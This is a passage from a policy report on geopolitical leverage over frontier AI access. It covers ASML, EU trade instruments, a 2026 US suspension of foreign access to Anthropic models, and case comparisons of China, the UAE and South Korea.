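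ASML could do damage faster by withdrawing its service engineers or switching machines off. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded, so Europe may have a kill switch of its own. But using it against TSMC would interrupt the production of phones, cars and medical equipment worldwide, and few people in Washington would expect the Netherlands to do that over access to frontier AI.

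The United States also has leverage over ASML. The company builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and other modules in Connecticut, while the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Washington could block exports of the American parts. Its export rules also cover some foreign-made machines that contain US components or depend on US technology. In October 2023 it used this power to control exports of certain DUV machines to China, even if they contained only a tiny share of American parts.

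So far Dutch export policy has mostly served American aims. After US pressure, the Netherlands did not renew ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China in 2019, and it added controls on advanced DUV machines in 2023. In Europe 2031's scenario, the Dutch give in to US demands on China again in 2028, the other member states offer little support and Europe gets nothing in return. This suggests that the Netherlands could use ASML more credibly by asking for access to models in exchange for further restrictions that the United States wants, since Washington would lose something only if it refused.

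Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, proposes a much harsher threat, in which Europe and its Asian allies would offer China chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States denied them frontier AI. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream politics. The threat would also be hard to believe, since most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence.

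In Reed's highlights, Leicht warns that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, Washington could retaliate with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or less help for Ukraine. It could presumably do the same if Europe threatened to hold back ASML's machines or close US companies' data centres. The risk of such retaliation is probably the biggest weakness of all European threats over AI, because the head of government has to consider what the country would lose elsewhere, even though the ministry responsible for cloud services may know exactly how much a data centre is worth to Anthropic.

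### Access to the European market

European customers bring US AI companies a lot of revenue, and the Commission can restrict what those companies sell. The EU also has a broader tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses, or threatens to use, trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can then impose tariffs, exclude the country's companies from public contracts, limit their services or restrict their intellectual property rights.

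The instrument is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has about eight weeks to decide whether it is coercion. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, have to agree. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. Europe 2031 presents a fictional scenario in which the vote falls short of the required majority. Governments with troops or large exports at stake would have reasons to hesitate in reality too.

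It also has a narrow purpose. The order of June 2026 would probably not have qualified, because the US government did not demand that Europe change any policy. An order that withheld a model until the Commission dropped an AI Act case would qualify much more clearly.

Merely threatening to use the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument may have some effect. In January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, and Trump withdrew the tariffs within days. US share prices had fallen sharply in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the threat influenced his decision.

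Retaliation over AI would need careful targeting. If the EU responded to the loss of one US model by banning others, it would lose access to even more models. Tariffs on unrelated goods would avoid this but invite tariffs in return.

A compute shortage would weaken market access as a bargaining tool. Suppose a US company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. Losing Europe would cost it that fifth if it had spare servers, but only 1% of its revenue if other customers were waiting to use the same servers at 95% of the European price. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes Daan Juijn, who helped write the scenario, making this point about the AI Act. He expects US companies to have "very little incentive" to serve Europe if compute becomes very scarce. The same shortage would make European data centres more valuable, so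 hosting a lot of compute would partly offset a region's loss of influence as a customer.

### Austria's proposal and promises from Washington

Some Europeans responded to the suspension by asking whether Anthropic itself could come to Europe. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the Austrian proposal on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Leicht had already raised the idea of attracting a US laboratory in March, in "Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?", published in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*.

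Europe could host Anthropic's data centres, its headquarters or a second research centre. A data centre in Austria would not have kept Fable 5 available, since the order bound Anthropic itself. Moving the headquarters would change more, because European courts and ministers would then have direct authority over the management. But Anthropic's researchers, investors and most of its compute are in the United States, and US export law would still cover technology developed there. The Commerce Department could require a licence before the weights left the country. A second research centre in Europe would be much easier to arrange and would build local expertise, but Washington could still stop Anthropic from sharing its best models with the centre.

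Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown. In his view, the June order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, and a White House that wanted to coerce Europe could do so in ways that would harm US companies less. He still recommends that the United States guarantee its allies access to American AI, because otherwise they will look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and Washington will find it harder to build an alliance around its own technology.

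Reiners reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, in late June without a guarantee of access to advanced chips and models. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign, but did not get even an informal promise. France had dropped its objections to joining after informal assurances that members would not have to copy US export controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU therefore kept some of its freedom to use those machines as a bargaining tool.

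A spoken promise would be worth little because a later administration could ignore it. A published export rule exempting named allies from restrictions on ordinary commercial models would be better. Washington could still repeal the rule, but only openly, and US companies could plan their contracts around it. For models like Mythos 5, which its maker does not sell to everyone, Leicht expects the United States to insist on common security standards and checks for ties to China. A government could start preparing its banks and power companies for those checks before negotiations begin.

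### Whether foreign leverage mattered in June

No public evidence shows that foreign pressure shortened the suspension. European leaders complained at the G7, but the EU did not threaten retaliation, and the Netherlands did not threaten to hold back ASML's machines. Europe also hosted little compute that it could have used as leverage. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

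Foreign partners were the last to get Mythos 5 back, which also suggests that allies had little influence. Foreign connections may have made matters worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed mentioned a Wired report that officials had acted partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the officials accused of having ties to China.

Foreign customers may have helped bring about a settlement without any government acting for them. Anthropic was losing revenue from them as well as from Americans, which gave it another reason to settle quickly. But the pressures inside the United States would probably have been enough on their own.

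The June suspension was therefore a weak test of the theory of mutual dependence, but it does show that a compute-for-access deal would not have covered a suspension that applied to everyone. Leicht said on 19 June that the suspension did not violate equal access, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. On that reading, a European country with a signed deal and a finished data centre would have had no claim against Anthropic during the suspension. A country negotiating such a deal now should ask for notice, a working substitute and the use of the accelerators whenever the service stops, even if it stops for everyone.

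## The same checks applied to China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and South Korea each have something that Europe lacks. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models and a growing number of accelerators. The UAE has money, electricity and an agreement with Washington on AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If physical supply alone decided access, South Korea should be secure and China should be shut out, whereas if law alone decided it, the UAE's agreement should be enough to secure its access.

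### China: good models and too few chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their models there. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Yet in early December 2026, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models.

Much of China's early progress came from chips that its companies bought legally. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, and DeepSeek took under two months to train its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US had banned the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before V3's release in December 2024, but DeepSeek kept the ones it had. An analyst at Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said Nvidia still accounted for 55% of China's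 AI chip market in 2025.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mostly without breaking any rule until November 2026. Hutong estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30% of their AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented compute to equal about a million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If a million is 30%, Chinese companies use the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s in total, including 2.3 million inside China.

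Some of the chips in China were smuggled in. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell how much Chinese developers depend on smuggling. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* names Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE as places from which organised smugglers had sent chips to China.

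Domestic chips are improving, but running a model on them is much easier than training one. When the Chinese company SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it working on their hardware the same day, according to Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. Judging by its name, the model is small. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had returned to Nvidia's. The Global Times, which is state-run and has an obvious interest in reporting progress, now says developers are training more models on Chinese chips.

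The supply of domestic chips is also limited. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues. Since December 2024, US rules have stopped Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China without a licence.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave his new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 on 6 December. According to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), he said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. MiniMax responded by redesigning the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations, and by using ordinary solid-state drives in the computation. Yan said this made M4 55 times as efficient as the company's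 system of two months earlier. A gain of that size probably depends on the task, but it shows that a shortage of computing power leads engineers to work on efficiency.

The shortage arises because many companies share the 2.3 million H100s, and each needs them for experiments and for serving its own customers. The final training run is not the cause, since all the chips together could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours, on the assumptions used earlier for a European cluster.

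In November 2026 a US rule on chips rented to Chinese companies made the shortage worse. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said losing access to these chips could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said it might scale back its data-centre plans. The Maybank analyst thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they may have to rent from larger rivals. The rule also disrupted business outside China. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

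The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that US AI companies, as well as the US government, are cracking down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on, including distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as a result. This would also affect Europeans, because Chinese open-weight models are their best fallback.

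Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. But Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report from early November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that shipment would have increased the compute inside China by roughly a quarter. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, despite having some US licences.

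China also lost an ally in Washington, where Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued for selling it chips. After the November scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, the company's board set up a committee to oversee export compliance, and Huang had less room to help when he returned as chief executive on 23 November. Compute-for-access deals assume that a US company will lobby for European governments, but its position can change just as quickly.

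China has never had to do without American hardware, so it is a better example of what a country can do with restricted hardware, many good engineers and a large home market than of what a country can do with no American hardware at all. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the new curbs to hurt in the short term and to speed up China's work on its own chips. The lag over the next year will be much better evidence than the lag so far.

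### The Emirati bargain

The UAE's agreement with the United States dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother, leads the project. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

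Under the terms Reuters reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for US companies building there, but the approvals came slowly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The two governments announce the agreement |
| October 2025 | Washington approves the first exports, but only for American companies |
| November 2025 | G42 gets approval to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
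| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42 and eight US companies no longer need a licence for each purchase |
| December 2026 | Builders finish the first two buildings, for 200 megawatts |
| April 2027 | G42's exemption expires |

G42 has had to meet more conditions at each step. It removed Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. When the first approvals left it out, G42 told Semafor that it had "gold-standard" security (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). The November 2025 approval required it to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). By February 2026, G42 was building a system to show US officials who was using its clusters. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* quotes a US official who called the system "unprecedented" and said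 other countries in Pax Silica might adopt it.

The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), goes further. It lets Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies, buy advanced chips without a licence, so the national oil company would need its own approval. The eight US companies on the list include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or get a new approval. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the rule itself gives 6 April twice.

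The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. Bloomberg reported that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that creating a new company in the United States is another option. Either would give the US government more direct power over the UAE's chosen national AI champion.

This is a jurisdictional rule much like the ones in CADA, except that the supplier wrote it. CADA would keep American-owned companies out of some European contracts, and the US rule will keep an Emirati-owned company from buying chips freely. The US rule has far more effect on access to AI because Washington controls the chips.

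### Who can take the chips away

The Commerce Department can change the July rule as easily as it made it, because US law exempts such rules from public consultation and the usual delay before they take effect. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommends using continued chip access to win further concessions, which suggests that American strategists see the lack of permanence as an advantage.

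American politics adds to the uncertainty. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. Before the chip approvals, a company linked to G42's chairman had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, and Democrats asked about the purchase at a congressional hearing. A State Department official denied a connection, and TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct. A later administration could still use these questions as a reason to review the deal.

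If the exemption ended, chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. G42 would have trouble replacing them, although the Emirati government could still buy its own chips or use a data centre run by one of the approved US companies. The agreement covers chips, not models. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, Emirati customers lost access along with everyone else.

The most destructive threat came from Iran, whose attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Iran's armed forces then named the Abu Dhabi campus, which lies near an air base that hosts US troops, as a possible target. According to people who spoke to Reuters, the UAE now plans to spread most of the campus over several sites, with air defences and some underground buildings. G42 says the work is going as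 planned. A large cluster in one place is efficient to run but easy to hit, a risk European planners have not had to think much about.

The first 200 megawatts are not yet serving customers. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two buildings have entered commissioning, when engineers test the equipment. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the developer is about to deliver another 100 megawatts in the emirate of Ajman. Getting this far took 19 months, which is fast by European standards. Power could become a constraint later. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

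The UAE's own models are a modest fallback. Its Technology Innovation Institute publishes the Falcon series, which includes an Arabic model from 2025. Falcon models are useful for local languages but well behind the frontier, so the country would probably turn to Chinese open-weight models if US models became unavailable. Running Chinese models on American chips might conflict with its promise to cut AI ties with China.

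### South Korea's memory and the June suspension

SK hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's HBM in 2025. South Korea also has advanced chip factories and its own accelerator designers. Samsung manufactures a chip for one of them, Rebellions, and supplies the chip's memory. No EU country can do as many of these steps at home, though Korean factories still need American and Dutch machines.

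South Korea has had little trouble buying chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the country would receive more than 260,000 GPUs over the following years, 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That is about 11 times the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, and running them would take roughly 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts of power. Nvidia depends on Korean memory and may have wanted to please its suppliers, but the buyers are rich companies in an allied country and might have got the chips anyway.

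South Korea's legal position is weaker than it looks. According to the July 2026 rule on the UAE, US regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but under Commerce Department guidance it was being enforced only for certain countries and companies based in them. South Korea and the EU were buying freely because of this guidance, which officials could withdraw without writing a new rule.

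South Korea's access to models differed from its access to chips. Samsung, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing early in June 2026 but lost it within days (Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Two days after the order, South Korea's science ministry was still asking Anthropic what had happened (서 (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*). Anthropic plainly wanted Korean customers, since it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, but it could not serve them because both models were still switched off (Nam (2026), in *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*).

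South Korea's memory chip industry gave it no visible advantage in getting access to frontier AI. Foreign Glasswing partners were the last to regain access to Mythos 5, and there is no public sign that Seoul threatened to withhold memory chips. US suspicions about SK Telecom may even have contributed to the order.

### Why memory is hard to use as a threat

A South Korean embargo on HBM would sharply slow the growth of world AI compute. Europe 2031 estimates that this compute is growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, if South Korea stopped supplying four-fifths of the memory for new accelerators, annual growth would fall from 120% to about 24% once chipmakers had used up their stocks. After a year of this slower growth, the world would have 44% less AI compute than expected. Europe could not cause a comparable loss by closing its data centres.

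But the damage would come slowly, because existing data centres would keep running, and South Korea would suffer first. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. SK hynix and Samsung would have to break multi-year contracts, and Micron, their American competitor, could raise its prices. The order to Anthropic, by contrast, took effect in hours and did the US government very little harm.

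Washington also has power over the two memory makers. Its 2024 controls already govern their HBM sales to China, and both run large factories there that need American equipment. At the end of 2025, the United States replaced their standing permission to import that equipment with annual licences. South Korea also relies on US troops to deter North Korea.

Lim Jong-in of Korea University told the Korea Times that South Korea should use its strength in manufacturing to become a trusted partner with continued access to AI. He expects this to require very strict cybersecurity. His approach is more realistic than a chip embargo. For example, Seoul could offer US companies priority for scarce memory chips in exchange for a written promise of equal access to models. The promise would be easiest to win during a shortage, and SK hynix expects the current one to last until 2030.

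### South Korea's national models

South Korea is also paying for its own models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and gave them access to GPUs and data. It planned to drop the weakest at regular intervals and wanted the winners to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

Naver, the country's largest internet company, had been eliminated by January 2026. Its model used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government required teams to train everything themselves. That rule builds expertise, which South Korea would need if foreign developers stopped publishing weights. It does little to secure continued access, because Alibaba could not have taken back the copy Naver already had.

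The suspension strengthened political support for the programme. *美가 끊자 흔들린 AI 생태계···다시 불붙은 '소버린 AI'* (유, 2026) describes growing calls to rely less on large foreign AI companies. Lim, though, thinks it will be extremely difficult for the programme to replace the leading models, and sees it mainly as a way to develop the domestic industry. If South Korea lost access to US models, it could immediately run its own or Chinese ones, and it will have more hardware per person to run them on than most of Europe. Its security agencies would still lose their best tool for finding software flaws.

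### What the comparison tests

| | China | United Arab Emirates | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has | Leading open-weight models, its own chips, many engineers | Capital, power and an agreement on chips | Most of the world's HBM, chip factories, free access to Nvidia's chips |
| What it lacks | Enough advanced chips | Its own frontier models and chip industry | A frontier model |
| Who can cut off new chips | The US government, and Beijing through import approvals | The US government | The US government |
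| Who can cut off US models | Already mostly closed | The US government or the maker | The US government or the maker |
| What it can run without US models | Its own models, about three months behind in early December | Falcon and foreign open-weight models | Its own and foreign open-weight models |

South Korea's experience is the clearest evidence against the view that physical supply decides everything. The country makes memory chips that every AI company needs, yet it lost access to a model overnight. This evidence is limited because the suspension also affected Americans and ended before Seoul had much time to bargain. A longer ban aimed only at foreigners might have led South Korea to use its memory supply as leverage, but nobody knows whether that would have worked.

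China's experience, by contrast, suggests that hardware is the main constraint when a country runs and improves its own models. Chinese developers have the weights, the engineers and government support, but they still name compute as their main limit. However, US law caused much of that shortage, and Beijing's import policy added to it. Law and hardware are hard to separate here, since export controls work by making hardware scarce.

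The UAE shows that a good agreement can improve access to chips without a new factory having to open. In May 2025 its companies needed a licence for every large purchase of chips, and 14 months later the most important buyers no longer needed one. But the agreement did not protect the data centres from missiles or give G42 a permanent right to buy chips.

Europe could copy only parts of these approaches. China has one government, 1.4 billion people and a protected market in which its AI companies could grow. The UAE has only about 11 million people, so 200 megawatts is a lot per person. To match that, the EU would need about 8 gigawatts, roughly four times the AI capacity that Europe 2031 estimates for all of Europe at the end of 2026. The UAE's rulers can also promise huge investments abroad without having to seek approval from 27 national parliaments, as the EU would. South Korea is the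 closest match, as a rich democracy that depends on the United States for its defence, but it has a far stronger chip industry than any EU country.

The three countries also differ in how Washington sees them. It treats China as a rival, so it would probably have restricted chip sales to China whatever China offered. The UAE had to prove that it was no longer close to China. South Korea, already an ally, had to prove little to buy chips, but its companies had to wait behind American ones for Mythos 5. A European government negotiating for access can therefore expect its alliance to help more with chips than with the models that Washington considers most dangerous.
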